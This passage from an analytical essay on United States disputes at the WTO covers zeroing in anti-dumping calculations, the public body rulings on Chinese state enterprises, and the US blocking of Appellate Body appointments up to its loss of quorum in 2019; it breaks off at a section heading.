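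The Agriculture Department responded in 2013 by requiring more detailed labels, but the WTO ruled against those too. In December 2015 arbitrators set the permitted retaliation at about $1 billion a year, and within two weeks Congress repealed the labeling requirement for beef and pork. Section 102 of the Uruguay Round Agreements Act had protected the statute in American courts, as the administration had promised. But Congress still gave up a consumer law to spare exporters from tariffs, which Nader had warned would happen.

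### Payment and refusal

Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies in 2005. Congress ended one of them, but the main payments to farmers continued, and in 2009 arbitrators authorised retaliation that could extend to American patents and copyrights. In 2010 the United States began paying $147 million a year to a Brazilian cotton fund, and Brazil held off retaliating. The payments stopped in 2013, and the two governments settled the case in 2014 for a final $300 million. The United States paid Brazil so that it could keep subsidising its own farmers. Jackson had warned in 2000 that rich countries might buy their way out of their obligations.

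Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, challenged the US federal laws against online gambling. The United States had opened "recreational services" to foreign companies but said it had never meant to include betting. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that the commitment did cover betting. It accepted that a country could ban online gambling to protect public morals, but ruled against the United States because American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States did not change its laws. It began withdrawing the commitment and compensated other members for the loss, but it reached no settlement with Antigua, which could retaliate by only $21 million a year.

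Two older rulings still appear on the Dispute Settlement Body's agenda. In 2000 a panel found that American law let too many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. The United States paid $3.3 million into a fund for European musicians to cover three years, then stopped paying. In 2001 Japan won a case over anti-dumping duties on hot-rolled steel. The Commerce Department recalculated the duties, but Congress never amended the statute that caused part of the violation.

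USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) records the latest reports on both cases. The steel report was the 269th in its series. The administration promised, as it had for years, to confer with Congress. It also reported on rulings about Korean washing machines and Chinese anti-dumping cases, and said it would "consult with interested parties" on them.

Whether Congress had to act and how much retaliation the United States faced seem to explain most of these outcomes. The United States usually complied when the president or an agency could act without Congress, as with gasoline and shrimp. Congress changed the laws on corporate taxes and meat labels when threatened with billions of dollars in retaliation, but it did not change the law over Antigua's $21 million or the European musicians' royalties. Defenders of the WTO agreement had said in 1994 that a losing country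 could refuse to comply and accept the consequences, and in practice the United States was freest to do so when the winning country was small.

### How zeroing works

A company dumps a product if it charges less for it abroad than at home. The dumping margin is the amount by which the adjusted home price, called the "normal value", exceeds the export price, as a percentage of the export price. The anti-dumping duty may not be higher than this margin. A company may make hundreds of export sales at different prices, so officials must combine many comparisons into one figure.

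In some of these comparisons the export price is higher than the home price, so the margin is negative. The Commerce Department replaced each negative margin with zero before adding up the results. *U.S. Anti-dumping* (Bown and Prusa 2011) gives an example of a company that makes nine one-unit sales in each market in September.

| Date | Home price ($) | Export price ($) | Difference ($) | Difference with zeroing ($) |
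|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 90 | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 September | 95 | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 September | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 September | 95 | 100 | −5 | 0 |
| 12 September | 95 | 105 | −10 | 0 |
| 16 September | 105 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 September | 105 | 110 | −5 | 0 |
| 20 September | 110 | 115 | −5 | 0 |
| 24 September | 110 | 120 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | 900 | 900 | 0 | 35 |

The margin is the total difference divided by the total value of the exports:

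- Without zeroing: 0 ÷ 900 = 0%
- With zeroing: 35 ÷ 900 = 3.9%

The company charged an average of $100 in both markets, yet with zeroing it would face a duty of 3.9%.

Zeroing can never lower a dumping margin, and it has a larger effect when prices vary more. Bown and Prusa calculate that a company whose export prices average 11% above its home price can still owe a duty if those prices fluctuate enough. The Cato Institute's *Zeroing* reports that the practice inflated the margin in 17 of 18 American determinations. Bown and Prusa thought that perhaps half of all American anti-dumping measures would disappear without zeroing, though the total value of the trade affected was fairly small.

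The USTR defends zeroing by arguing that the rules allow officials to examine each sale separately and collect duties only on the dumped ones. That argument works only if each sale can count as dumping on its own. If dumping means selling a product more cheaply abroad in general, the higher-priced sales are part of the evidence. In *The Zeroing Issue*, Bown and Sykes found no sound economic reason for zeroing but were ambivalent about how the Appellate Body handled it.

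### Article 17.6(ii)

The special rule on interpretation that American negotiators had obtained for dumping cases is Article 17.6(ii) of the Anti-Dumping Agreement. Its first sentence requires panels to interpret the agreement by the customary rules of international law. Under its second sentence, if a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", the panel must uphold a national authority's measure that rests on one of them.

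The United States read the second sentence as an instruction to defer. The agreement does not mention zeroing. In the United States' view, if a competent lawyer could read the agreement as either permitting or prohibiting the practice, the judges had to accept the American reading, even if they preferred another.

The Appellate Body treated the two sentences as steps. Judges first had to apply the customary rules, which look to a treaty's ordinary meaning, context and purpose. The second sentence applied only if two readings remained. In a 2009 zeroing case, the judges added that the customary rules are meant to narrow the range of possible meanings, not to produce competing ones. They never found that a reading permitting zeroing survived the first step.

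This reading left the second sentence with very little effect. Treaty texts are often vague, and trained lawyers who apply the same rules to them often disagree. The American reading also has a difficulty. American negotiators had wanted panels to accept any "reasonable" interpretation, but other governments agreed only to "permissible" ones, with the customary rules placed first. If any arguable reading were enough, each country could apply its own version of the agreement to other countries' exports.

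### The zeroing cases

The European Community, which had also used zeroing, was the first government to lose a case over it. India challenged its duties on bed linen. The agreement's usual method compares the average home price with an average of "all comparable export transactions", and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that officials who turned some results into zeros were not fully counting all the sales. The European Community stopped zeroing.

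Canada won the same point against the United States over softwood lumber in 2004. The Commerce Department then recalculated the lumber duties with a second method, which compares individual sales, and kept zeroing. A panel accepted this because the rule for the second method does not contain the phrase "all comparable export transactions". The Appellate Body reversed the panel in 2006 because it thought it would be illogical for two methods with the same purpose to give systematically different results.

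The next argument was over how the United States collects duties. An American importer pays a deposit when the goods arrive, and the Commerce Department works out the final duty later in an annual review. The agreement's rules on comparing prices refer to "the investigation phase". Panels in cases brought by Japan and Mexico agreed with the United States that this wording allowed zeroing in reviews, but the Appellate Body overruled both. It reasoned that otherwise a country with the American system could zero, while one that fixed its duties in advance, as the Europeans did, could not.

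In the 2009 case, the panel expressed sympathy for the American position but followed the Appellate Body. One of the appeal judges wrote separately that both sides had serious arguments, but that a court had to end the debate at some point. By about 2010, Bown and Prusa counted at least 22 decisions against zeroing, half of them by the Appellate Body. The Appellate Body had probably spent more time on zeroing than on any other issue.

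Compliance was easier for the European Union, which calculated a dumping margin once and applied it to later imports. The United States recalculated margins every year for companies from more than 50 WTO members, and each new calculation could lead to another complaint. The United States dropped zeroing from most new investigations in 2007. In 2012 it promised the European Union that it would remove zeroing from "all ongoing and future cases", according to EUbusiness.

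The United States still had a third method. If a company aims low prices at particular buyers, regions or periods, officials may compare the average home price with each export sale. Washington had a good mathematical argument for zeroing here. In the September example the average home price is $100. The differences between that price and the nine export prices are 25, 25, 5, 0, −5, −5, −10, −15 and −20, which again add up to zero. This is no accident. For *n* sales, with an average home price *N* and export prices *p*:

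(*N* − *p*₁) + (*N* − *p*₂) + … + (*N* − *p*ₙ) = *n* × (*N* − average *p*)

The third method therefore gives the same answer as comparing two averages. Without zeroing, the exception for targeted dumping would identify no dumping that the ordinary rule missed. With zeroing, the margin in the example would be 55 ÷ 900, or 6.1%.

The Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2016, in South Korea's case over washing machines. It ruled that officials should apply the third method only to the suspiciously cheap group of sales and count every sale within that group. This gave the exception a purpose without zeroing, though few readers would have found such a procedure in the text on their own. In 2019 another lumber panel refused to follow the ruling and allowed zeroing under the third method. *United States Antidumping Measures Applying Differential Pricing Methodology to Softwood Lumber* calls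 this departure "remarkable". By the USTR's count, it was the fifth panel to disagree with the Appellate Body about zeroing.

### Chinese state enterprises as "public bodies"

Most of the zeroing cases were disputes between the United States and its allies. In March 2011 the United States lost a case that affected its ability to respond to Chinese subsidies. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, a country may impose countervailing duties on subsidised imports if the money or goods came from "a government or any public body". The agreement does not define "public body". Chinese manufacturers bought steel and other materials from state-owned companies and borrowed from state-owned banks. If these companies and banks were public bodies, the United States could treat their low prices and cheap loans as subsidies.

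The Commerce Department had treated companies as public bodies mainly because the Chinese state held most of their shares. A panel accepted this and defined a public body as any entity that a government controls. The Appellate Body reversed the panel. It held that a public body must possess or exercise "governmental authority", and that investigators must examine what the company does and how it is connected to the state.

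Hart and Murrill compare the two decisions step by step. The panel and the Appellate Body both consulted English, French and Spanish dictionaries, found no clear answer, and looked at the same surrounding words. The panel then gave weight to the agreement's purpose, which is to restrain subsidies, and thought a narrow definition would defeat it. The Appellate Body thought this purpose supported neither reading. It also drew on United Nations draft articles about when a state is responsible for the acts of others.

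The United States cared about the definition because governmental authority is harder to prove than ownership, particularly if the foreign government discloses little. The USTR argued that many state enterprises could now subsidise their customers without facing countervailing duties. The concern persisted after the officials who first raised it had left, and WITA, a Washington trade association, found that the Biden administration and Congress shared it.

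The United States could still act against Chinese state companies after the ruling. In the same case, the Appellate Body upheld the Commerce Department's finding that China's state-owned banks were public bodies, because the department had evidence that they carried out government policy. But the department lost further cases over the quality of its evidence. When the Appellate Body considered the definition of a public body again in 2019, one of its judges dissented, arguing that the definition was flawed and that "undue emphasis on 'precedent'" had kept it in place.

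The United States lost a second point in 2011. It had imposed anti-dumping and countervailing duties on the same Chinese goods. Because it considered Chinese prices unreliable, it based the anti-dumping duty on a normal value built from costs elsewhere. A subsidy lowers the export price but not a normal value built in this way, so the anti-dumping duty may already offset the subsidy, and a full countervailing duty then offsets it again. The judges ruled that a countervailing duty that offset the subsidy a second time was not an "appropriate" amount. The USTR replied that the word concerned how governments collect duties, not how they calculate them. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 2012 requiring the Commerce Department to correct for double counting where it could.

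### Interpretation or overreach

The United States accused the Appellate Body of overreaching by creating obligations that no government had accepted. The United States made this accusation about safeguards as early as 2001, and the USTR lists formal objections to rulings on steel, zeroing, public bodies, meat labels and washing machines. The United States also had procedural complaints, but these were less serious.

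The charge is strongest on zeroing. The United States and the European Community both zeroed before and after they signed the agreement, and Japan did not challenge the American practice until 2004. Neither Congress nor American negotiators thought they had given up the practice. The judges also changed their reasoning. They first relied on the word "all" in the text on one method, and later said the word was unnecessary for another. They also relied on "product as a whole", a phrase that does not appear in the agreement. Above all, Article 17.6(ii) set out how they should resolve a real doubt. Several panels had applied the customary rules and found zeroing lawful, and it is hard to see why their reading was not even permissible.

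The judges' defenders can point out that the agreement requires a "fair comparison" between prices. It is hard to call a method fair if it finds dumping when average prices are equal. Exporting countries had also bargained for limits on anti-dumping duties, and the Dispute Settlement Understanding protects existing rights as well as forbidding new obligations. If the judges had allowed the United States to use zeroing, Japan and Brazil could have said that the judges were taking away those rights.

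The arguments on safeguards are more evenly balanced. The old GATT text permits emergency tariffs when imports surge because of "unforeseen developments", but the newer safeguards agreement omits these words. The Appellate Body held that both texts applied and that officials had to show the unforeseen development in a published report before they acted. The American objection was reasonable, since the newer text sets out what such a report must contain without mentioning unforeseen developments. But the condition was already in the GATT, and ignoring it would have left without effect words that governments had chosen to keep.

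The text gave even less guidance on what counts as a public body, and no rule like Article 17.6(ii) required the judges to prefer the national authority's reading. Hart and Murrill think reasonable interpreters could reach either result. On this view, the tribunal had to choose one reading of an ambiguous text to answer the question the two governments had put to it.

That defence explains why the judges had to rule, but not why they had to rule so broadly. They could have read unclear text as leaving governments free to act, or ruled only on the Chinese companies before them without giving a general definition. But they did begin with narrow rulings on zeroing, and after each one the Commerce Department moved to the next method, which led to another case.

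The members could have settled these questions themselves. In November 2007 the chairman of the WTO's talks on anti-dumping rules circulated a draft that would have allowed much of the zeroing the judges had banned. Many governments objected, and a year later his next draft only recorded the disagreement. The United States and Chile had also proposed in 2003 to give governments more control over the tribunal, partly by letting the two sides in a case delete findings that neither wanted, but the members never agreed to it.

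## The first vetoes of Appellate Body members, to 2016

American officials could not get the WTO's rules changed, but appointments to the Appellate Body require consensus, so they could block any appointment on their own. The Obama administration used this power against three people between 2011 and 2016. The last was a sitting member from South Korea, and the administration cited his rulings as the reason.

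### Complaints from Congress and the Bush administration

Congress had put its own complaints into law nine years before the first of these episodes, in the findings of the Trade Act of August 2002. The findings, printed in the U.S. Code's *Bipartisan Trade Promotion Authority*, make support for more trade conditional on dispute settlement that neither adds to nor diminishes what governments have agreed. Congress wrote that a "recent pattern of decisions" restricting trade remedies had "raised concerns". It also wanted the judges to apply Article 17.6 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement properly, deferring to governments on both law and facts. A Senate report on the act contained a stronger accusation, that the judges had substantially rewritten part of the subsidies agreement.

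The act required the administration to send Congress a strategy for dealing with the WTO's judges. The Commerce Department delivered it on 30 December 2002, and its tone was mild. The department concluded that the United States had fared well overall. Its main criticism was that the judges did not recognise that a treaty term could have several reasonable meanings, and its chief example was the ruling on hot-rolled steel from Japan.

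Senator Max Baucus asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine the WTO's trade remedy rulings, and in July 2003 it reported the views of 18 legal experts. Most thought that the judges had not exceeded their authority or created new obligations, though a significant minority strongly disagreed. Nearly all, including harsh critics of the rulings, agreed that the WTO treated the United States like everyone else. GAO's own count supported this view, since the judges had rejected 57% of the American agency decisions they examined in trade remedy cases and 56% of other countries'. American officials told GAO that the rulings had not yet significantly impaired their use of trade remedies, but they worried about what would come next. The Commerce Department objected to GAO's choice of experts.

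The Bush administration raised these complaints in negotiations. It made a proposal with Chile in 2003, and USTR also lists papers from 2005 and 2006 on how judges should interpret the agreements, when they could draw on other international law, and how members could gain more control. Members did not amend the dispute rules.

### How governments screened candidates

Governments had meanwhile become more selective about the judges. They nominate candidates, and a committee of the WTO's Director-General and the chairs of five WTO bodies looks for one that every WTO member will accept. Elsig (2013), in *The EU as an Effective Trade Power*, reconstructed how this worked in practice, partly from interviews with people involved.

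In 1995 the United States wanted independent judges. It expected to win more cases than it lost and deliberately nominated two people willing to rule against it. WTO members chose James Bacchus, a former congressman who had helped get the WTO agreement through Congress.

By 2001 governments were questioning candidates about their views in private meetings, and candidates had begun travelling to the main capitals. The United States rejected two prominent European nominees who had written widely about WTO law. The seat went to Giorgio Sacerdoti, an Italian professor who had published nothing on it and so had taken no position that might offend a powerful member. One candidate in the 2009 round recalled that governments asked about zeroing, judges who filled gaps in the agreements, and whether judges should dissent more often.

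The United States also changed what it looked for in its own nominees. According to USTR's *United States Nominates WTO Appellate Body Candidates* (2003), it nominated Merit Janow, a Columbia law professor, and Robert Lighthizer in September 2003. Lighthizer later became Donald Trump's Trade Representative. Elsig writes that one of the two was a critic of the Appellate Body and that the USTR expected the other WTO members to avoid the critic. They chose Janow. She then sat on several trade remedy cases that the United States lost, which displeased the USTR, and she did not seek a second term. In 2007 both American nominees were former USTR negotiators. The other members worried about these ties but accepted Jennifer Hillman, who had also been the USTR's chief lawyer.

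Elsig and Pollack (2014), in *Agents, Trustees, and International Courts*, studied every appointment over 15 years and found that the process had become steadily more political. Governments supported candidates who shared their views and opposed those they considered activist or biased. Screening gave them only weak control, though, because judges decided in private and mostly by consensus, and a government could seldom tell whether its candidate had argued for its position. Janow's four years suggest that even the nominating country could misjudge its candidate.

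### Jennifer Hillman, 2011

Reappointment gave governments a second chance to object to a member. According to Hart and Murrill, the United States went beyond negotiation under the Obama administration and began withholding support from individual candidates.

The United States never formally vetoed Hillman in the DSB. In April 2011 the DSB's chair announced that she would not seek a second term (*New Appellate Body Members Needed*, 2011). But according to sources quoted in Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR Blocks Hillman's Bid For Second WTO Appellate Body Term*, she had wanted one and gave up when her own government opposed her.

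The administration gave no public explanation. It reportedly said it had no replacement in mind and that reappointing Hillman did not fit its plans for the institution. The economist Gary Hufbauer, quoted in *More on Appellate Body Nominations* (2011), pointed out that the United States had never before denied its own appointee a second term. He predicted that people would suspect Washington of wanting a judge "more attentive to US positions". Elsig's account supports that suspicion. The USTR had been encouraging judges to dissent, and Hillman had written a subtle dissenting view in one important trade remedy case, but American officials were still not entirely satisfied with her.

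At the end of August the administration nominated two trade lawyers, Thomas Graham and John Greenwald, and Graham got the seat. Elsig warned two years later that this "hire-and-fire attitude" could paralyse the Appellate Body, because an American judge who had to satisfy the USTR would find it harder to reach agreement with six colleagues.

### James Gathii, 2013–14

In the next case, Kenya nominated James Gathii, a law professor in Chicago who had never sat on the Appellate Body, for the seat that David Unterhalter left in December 2013. WTO members had planned to choose Unterhalter's successor in November 2013. The United States blocked a consensus on Gathii, who would have been the first black African on the Appellate Body, according to *The U.S. is causing a major controversy in the World Trade Organization* (2016), a Good Authority article by Elsig, Pollack and the law professor Gregory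 Shaffer.

*上訴機構成員選任制度之問題與展望* (王 and 蘇, 2014), a Taiwanese account from the time, is more cautious. It describes disagreements among several members over the candidates' ability and over which countries the Appellate Body should represent, and says political interference was possible but unproven. In May 2014 the members agreed to start again with new nominations. That September they appointed Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing to the seat, which had been empty for almost ten months.

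### The case against Seung Wha Chang

Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean expert on trade law, wanted a second term when his first ended on 31 May 2016. On 12 May the United States announced that it would not agree. It explained itself at a DSB meeting on 23 May, and Kanth (2016), in *Isolated US, still vetoes Chang reappointment to AB*, reported the explanation from people in the room. The United States cited four appeals that Chang had heard, in some of them as the presiding judge:

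- **Panama against Argentina**, over Argentine restrictions on goods and services. The Appellate Body reversed the panel and then made further remarks that, in the American view, the decision did not require. The United States said that the Appellate Body was not an academic body and could not make law.
- **The United States against India**, over restrictions on American farm products. The United States had won this case, but it objected to long passages that it thought had nothing to do with the points the two sides had raised.
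- **China against the United States**, over countervailing duties. The United States accused the judges of applying new standards instead of weighing the evidence and arguments before them. It said they could not make a party's case for it or behave like independent investigators.
- **China against the United States**, over anti-dumping and countervailing duties. The judges had examined the meaning of American law, which the United States considers a question of fact and so beyond their reach. It had made the same objection in July 2014, soon after the ruling.

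Hart and Murrill quote the American statement that the Appellate Body's role was not to "engage in abstract discussions" or to spend resources on matters that would not help resolve a dispute. Payosova and colleagues note the American complaint that later panels treated such remarks, known as *obiter dicta* ("things said in passing"), as precedent, so a government could be bound by a remark made in someone else's case.

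The United States won one of the four cases on the list and was not a party to another, so the list does not look like simple revenge for defeats. But the other two were Chinese challenges to American trade remedies. The Financial Times' *US accused of undermining WTO* (2016) linked the veto to a coming fight with China over anti-dumping duties.

### Judging one member for a collective ruling

The other six judges had already answered in a letter of 18 May, described in *AB members challenge US over reappointment of Seung Wha Chang* (Kanth, 2016). They wrote that the three judges on an appeal always discuss it with the other four before deciding, so nobody could attribute a ruling to one person. They accepted that they had no right to reappointment and left it to governments to say whether they had always kept within their mandate. But they objected to tying a colleague's job to particular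 rulings, and to doing so in public, because governments had to be able to trust that judges were independent. The first name among the six was that of the Appellate Body's chair, Thomas Graham, whom the Obama administration had chosen to replace Hillman.

All 13 living former members, three of them American, wrote a similar letter on 31 May. They argued that a government's disagreement with a ruling "does not necessarily mean" that the judges had exceeded their authority.

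South Korea told the DSB that judges in their first term would now think about how large countries would react to a ruling instead of about the merits of the case. It also argued that replacing a judge would not settle governments' disagreement about where the Appellate Body's mandate ended, and proposed that members discuss that boundary directly. India asked whether the other judges who had heard the four cases were equally at fault, and whether a developing country could now veto a judge for giving too little weight to the special treatment that the agreements promise poorer members.

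No government defended the United States. *WTO Members scold an isolated US over AB veto* (Raja 2016) describes a joint statement in June by 15 members, including Brazil, Canada, the European Union and Mexico. They conceded that a member could disagree with a proposed reappointment but rejected the American reasons. *The Obama Administration's Attack on Appellate Body Independence* (2016), by an American critic, compares the veto with the Senate's refusal that year to consider Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court.

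Good Authority reports that the USTR had also pressed for private meetings with judges who were seeking reappointment while hearing American cases. WTO rules forbid a judge to meet one side alone, so a judge who agreed would have broken the rules, and one who refused would have had reason to fear being denied a second term.

### The American answer

The United States replied that reappointment was for WTO members to decide and that they should not take it lightly. It argued that trust in the Appellate Body depended on holding its judges accountable. It called the six judges' letter unfortunate and said they were again stepping outside their role by writing to governments about a reappointment.

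The United States had the stronger legal argument. The Dispute Settlement Understanding allows a second term but does not guarantee one. Law360's *US Is Correct In Blocking WTO Appellate Body Appointment* (2016) made this argument, while acknowledging that nobody had previously blocked a sitting judge who sought reappointment. Payosova and colleagues also think the United States was right on the law. Its opponents relied on an unwritten tradition of nearly automatic renewal.

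The argument that nobody can blame one judge for a collective ruling also goes too far. If it were fully correct, governments could never consider a judge's work when deciding on a second term, and the decision would have little purpose. But the United States applied its standard unevenly. Graham and another of the six, Ujal Singh Bhatia, had begun second terms in December 2015, when three of the four disputed rulings were already public. The United States held only Chang responsible for those rulings, although the whole Appellate Body had made them.

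The legal right to refuse reappointment does not answer the objection about independence either, because a judge who may lose the post over a ruling has a personal interest in how the case comes out. The simplest remedy was to abolish the second term. The former judges suggested a single, longer term, and in October 2016 Brazil, India, South Korea and Mexico proposed limiting future judges to one term. The United States refused. According to Raja (2016), it said the proposal would "fix something we don't agree is a problem". A single term would have protected the judges, but governments would have lost their only chance to act on a judge's record.

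### Blocking a person and blocking the process

After each of these episodes the members filled the seat, and the United States let them.

| Person | Position | American action | Who took the seat | Time vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Hillman, 2011 | Judge wanting a second term | Withheld support before any vote | Thomas Graham | None |
| James Gathii, 2013–14 | New candidate | Blocked a consensus | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing | Almost ten months |
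| Seung Wha Chang, 2016 | Judge seeking a second term | Announced a veto and gave reasons | Hyun Chong Kim | About six months |

Kim was also South Korean. He and Hong Zhao of China joined in late 2016, according to the WTO's *Appellate Body* (2017), and the tribunal again had all seven members.

Other governments can satisfy an objection to one person by choosing someone else, so the tribunal keeps working. The pressure falls on the judges, who learn what may lose them a second term. In 2016 few of them faced that pressure directly. Of the six who signed the letter, five were already in their second and last term, and only Servansing could still be reappointed. The veto also did not produce an Appellate Body that the United States liked better. In September 2016, four months after rejecting Chang, the United States again objected at the DSB to a zeroing ruling, this time on South Korean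 washing machines.

If a government objects to filling any seat at all, no replacement candidate can satisfy it. The other governments must then change the tribunal or watch it shrink as terms expire. The United States took this approach under President Trump. *Appellate Body Appointments* (2017) noted that by August 2017 the United States seemed unwilling to fill any vacancy until WTO members had discussed its complaints.

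## The refusal of all appointments, 2017–2019

Under President Trump, the United States went from rejecting particular judges to refusing to let the WTO fill any seat on the Appellate Body. Because judges served fixed terms, the body shrank from seven judges in June 2017 to one in December 2019 without the United States having to remove anyone.

### From seven members to none

| Date | Who left | Reason | Members remaining |
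|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández (Mexico) | Second term ended | 6 |
| 1 August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim (South Korea) | Resigned | 5 |
| 11 December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche (Belgium) | Second term ended | 4 |
| 30 September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing (Mauritius) | First term ended, no reappointment | 3 |
| 10 December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia (India) and Thomas Graham (United States) | Second terms ended | 1 |
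| 30 November 2020 | Hong Zhao (China) | First term ended | 0 |

The European Union, not the United States, may have caused the first vacancy. According to a timeline by Payosova and colleagues, the European Union blocked a successor to Ramírez-Hernández, and the American refusal began that summer.

Kim had served eight months when he left to become South Korea's trade minister. He did not give the 90 days' notice that the Appellate Body's procedures required. He had been working on an appeal about European duties on fatty alcohols, and the ruling came out after he resigned. The United States said another judge should have taken his place.

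From October 2018 the three remaining judges had to hear every new appeal, so a conflict of interest for any one of them could have stopped a case. When Bhatia's and Graham's terms ended, the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals. It had 13 appeals pending on 11 December 2019 and decided only three of them (Van den Bossche 2021, *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body*).

Zhao stayed on alone for almost a year. In March 2020 the United States argued that she was not a member of the Appellate Body, because she was affiliated with a research institute under China's commerce ministry and the rules forbid ties to a government. The United States had not formally objected when the WTO's members appointed her in 2016.

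### The American case

Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative and a former nominee for the Appellate Body, ran the policy. He complained that the WTO was becoming "a litigation-centered organization", in which governments litigated for concessions they could not get by negotiating. A July 2020 statement to the Senate Finance Committee quoted the remark.

In 2018 American delegates raised their complaints one at a time in the Dispute Settlement Body, objecting in February to judges who stayed on after their terms, in June to missed deadlines and in October to unnecessary rulings. Lighthizer's office collected the complaints in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), published on 11 February, two months after the Appellate Body lost its quorum. Lighthizer said that successive administrations and Congress had raised these concerns for more than 20 years,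 according to Thompson Hine's *USTR's Report Lambastes WTO's Appellate Body for Failing to Follow WTO Rules* (2020).

The USTR also revived the main argument of 1994. It wrote that the American constitutional system gave no legitimacy to a rule that "three individuals sitting in Geneva" imposed without US agreement or congressional approval. In 1994 the Clinton administration had assured Congress that the WTO could not impose such a rule.

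Much of the USTR's report concerns rulings on zeroing, public bodies and other trade remedy issues, where the meaning of the agreements was open to argument. Its procedural charges are easier to judge, because anyone can compare what the Appellate Body did with the text of the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU). The fullest replies come from Van den Bossche, who was defending his own work.

#### The 90-day limit

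By the USTR's count, the Appellate Body met the 90-day limit in 87 of its first 101 appeals, up to 2011, and obtained the parties' consent before exceeding it in the other 14. It then took 104 days to decide an appeal about American limits on Chinese tyres, without obtaining consent. The United States had won that case but still objected, and Japan, Australia, Chile, Argentina, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised similar concerns. Leaving out the huge disputes over Airbus and Boeing, the average appeal lengthened from about 90 days before this case to 133 days afterwards. The Appellate Body completed no appeals on time after May 2014.

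Van den Bossche answers that appeals had become far larger and more complex, and that no other international court works under such a strict deadline. He also defends the decision to stop asking for consent to extensions, arguing that a government that had won before the panel could have refused and forced the judges to rush the other side's appeal. The tribunal was also short of staff, and he writes that the United States in particular opposed hiring more because it thought a smaller staff would make overreach less likely.

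These are good explanations for the delays, but the DSU makes no exception for difficult cases. The American position was not entirely consistent either, since the United States had for years accepted late rulings when the parties consented, which the DSU does not allow. Hart and Murrill suggest that the United States sometimes objected more to the lack of consultation than to the delay.

The United States also argued that a late report was not an Appellate Body report, and that members could therefore adopt it only by positive consensus. This would have given losing governments back their old GATT veto whenever the judges missed the deadline. The European Union and others disagreed.

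#### Judges whose terms had ended

In February 1996 the Appellate Body adopted Rule 15 of its working procedures. The rule let a judge whose term had ended finish any appeal already assigned to them, with the Appellate Body's authorisation and after notice to the Dispute Settlement Body. The United States objected that only the WTO's members could appoint judges or extend their terms. India had made the same objection in 1996, though it understood the practical need for the rule.

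Some judges stayed on for more than a year after their terms ended. In 2008 the Appellate Body assigned one of them to a case three days before his term ended. The USTR also complained about the judges' pay. They received about 9,400 Swiss francs a month plus a fee for each day worked, so they earned more if an appeal dragged on. The total could reach about 300,000 francs a year. Governments had chosen this arrangement in 1995 because they expected few appeals. Van den Bossche writes that the United States and others later fiercely resisted making the posts full-time.

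The Appellate Body pointed out that other international courts let departing judges finish their cases. The USTR replied that governments had written this permission into the International Court of Justice's statute, whereas the Appellate Body had written Rule 15 itself. The DSU requires the Appellate Body to draw up its own working procedures, and Hart and Murrill think the validity of Rule 15 depends on whether that power includes filling gaps in the DSU.

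Rule 15 was a sensible way to avoid restarting appeals, but its legal basis was doubtful, and the judges could have asked governments to approve it. The American refusal to appoint successors then made the WTO rely on the rule more. When the United States won a ruling against European subsidies to Airbus in May 2018, the terms of two of the judges had already expired. The United States objected to their taking part but accepted the ruling. In September 2019 it voted to adopt a report on Ukrainian fertiliser duties after arguing that the report was invalid.

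#### Facts and domestic law

Appeals are limited to questions of law, but the judges also reviewed some of the panels' findings of fact. Under Article 11 of the DSU, a panel "should make an objective assessment" of the facts, and the judges reasoned that a panel that failed to do so had made a legal error. In 1998 they required an "egregious error" that called the panel's good faith into question. By 2011 they were also asking whether the panel had given a "reasoned and adequate" explanation. This gave losing governments more reason to argue the facts again, which lengthened appeals.

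The USTR noticed that the judges had read "should" in Article 11 as a command but treated "in no case shall" in the deadline rule as advice. Van den Bossche replies that somebody must be able to correct a panel that blatantly violated due process in reaching its findings. This argument justifies some review, but not a standard that changes from case to case. Hart and Murrill also found the Appellate Body inconsistent, though they thought this might be a mistake rather than an attempt to gain power.

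The American argument was stronger on domestic law. International tribunals normally treat the meaning of a country's own law as a fact. A panel first establishes what a statute does, then decides whether that breaks a WTO rule, and only the second step is a question of WTO law. In 2002, however, the Appellate Body interpreted for itself an American law on trademarks linked to property confiscated by Cuba. It broadly agreed with the panel's reading, but the United States objected that the Appellate Body had no authority to review that reading.

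The USTR lists 11 other WTO members that had called domestic law a matter of fact in their own disputes, including China, the European Union, India and Canada. Van den Bossche concedes that if the Appellate Body reviewed such findings when nobody had challenged the panel's objectivity, "it did so in error".

#### Advisory opinions

The United States used the term "advisory opinions" for rulings on questions that the judges did not need to answer. Its favourite example was Panama's case against Argentina, which it had also cited against Seung Wha Chang. It counted 46 pages of unnecessary analysis in that case.

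More governments had objected to an earlier example. In 2008 the Appellate Body ruled on a European challenge to trade sanctions that Canada and the United States were still applying with the WTO's permission. It found no violation but recommended that the parties begin another case. The United States and nine other members, including Japan, Mexico, Australia and South Korea, criticised that recommendation.

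The judges' main defence was Article 17.12 of the DSU, which requires them to "address each of the issues raised" in an appeal. The USTR answered that the judges could address an issue by explaining why they need not decide it, as they had done in other cases. Van den Bossche thinks both parties to a dispute deserve a full answer and points out that they may disagree about what is needed to settle it. This is a reasonable defence of long rulings on contested points, but it does not justify the 2008 recommendation, because the Appellate Body had found nothing to correct.

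#### Precedent

In a 2008 case about stainless steel, the Appellate Body said that panels should follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. Georgetown Law's *Should the WTO recognize legal precedent?* sets out the American objection that the DSU contains no such test. Under the WTO agreements, only the members, acting together, can adopt binding interpretations. The USTR added that a government could now be bound by a ruling in a case it had taken no part in, and that countries would not negotiate new rules if they could get the same result from a judge.

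Van den Bossche replies that precedent was never formally binding. The DSU says the system should provide "security and predictability", and governments can reasonably expect the same question to get the same answer. A tribunal that allowed Japan a practice it had forbidden to Brazil would be hard to defend. But the distinction between binding precedent and "cogent reasons" made little difference to a panel that expected the Appellate Body to reverse its ruling, as it had reversed earlier panels on zeroing.

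#### How far other members agreed

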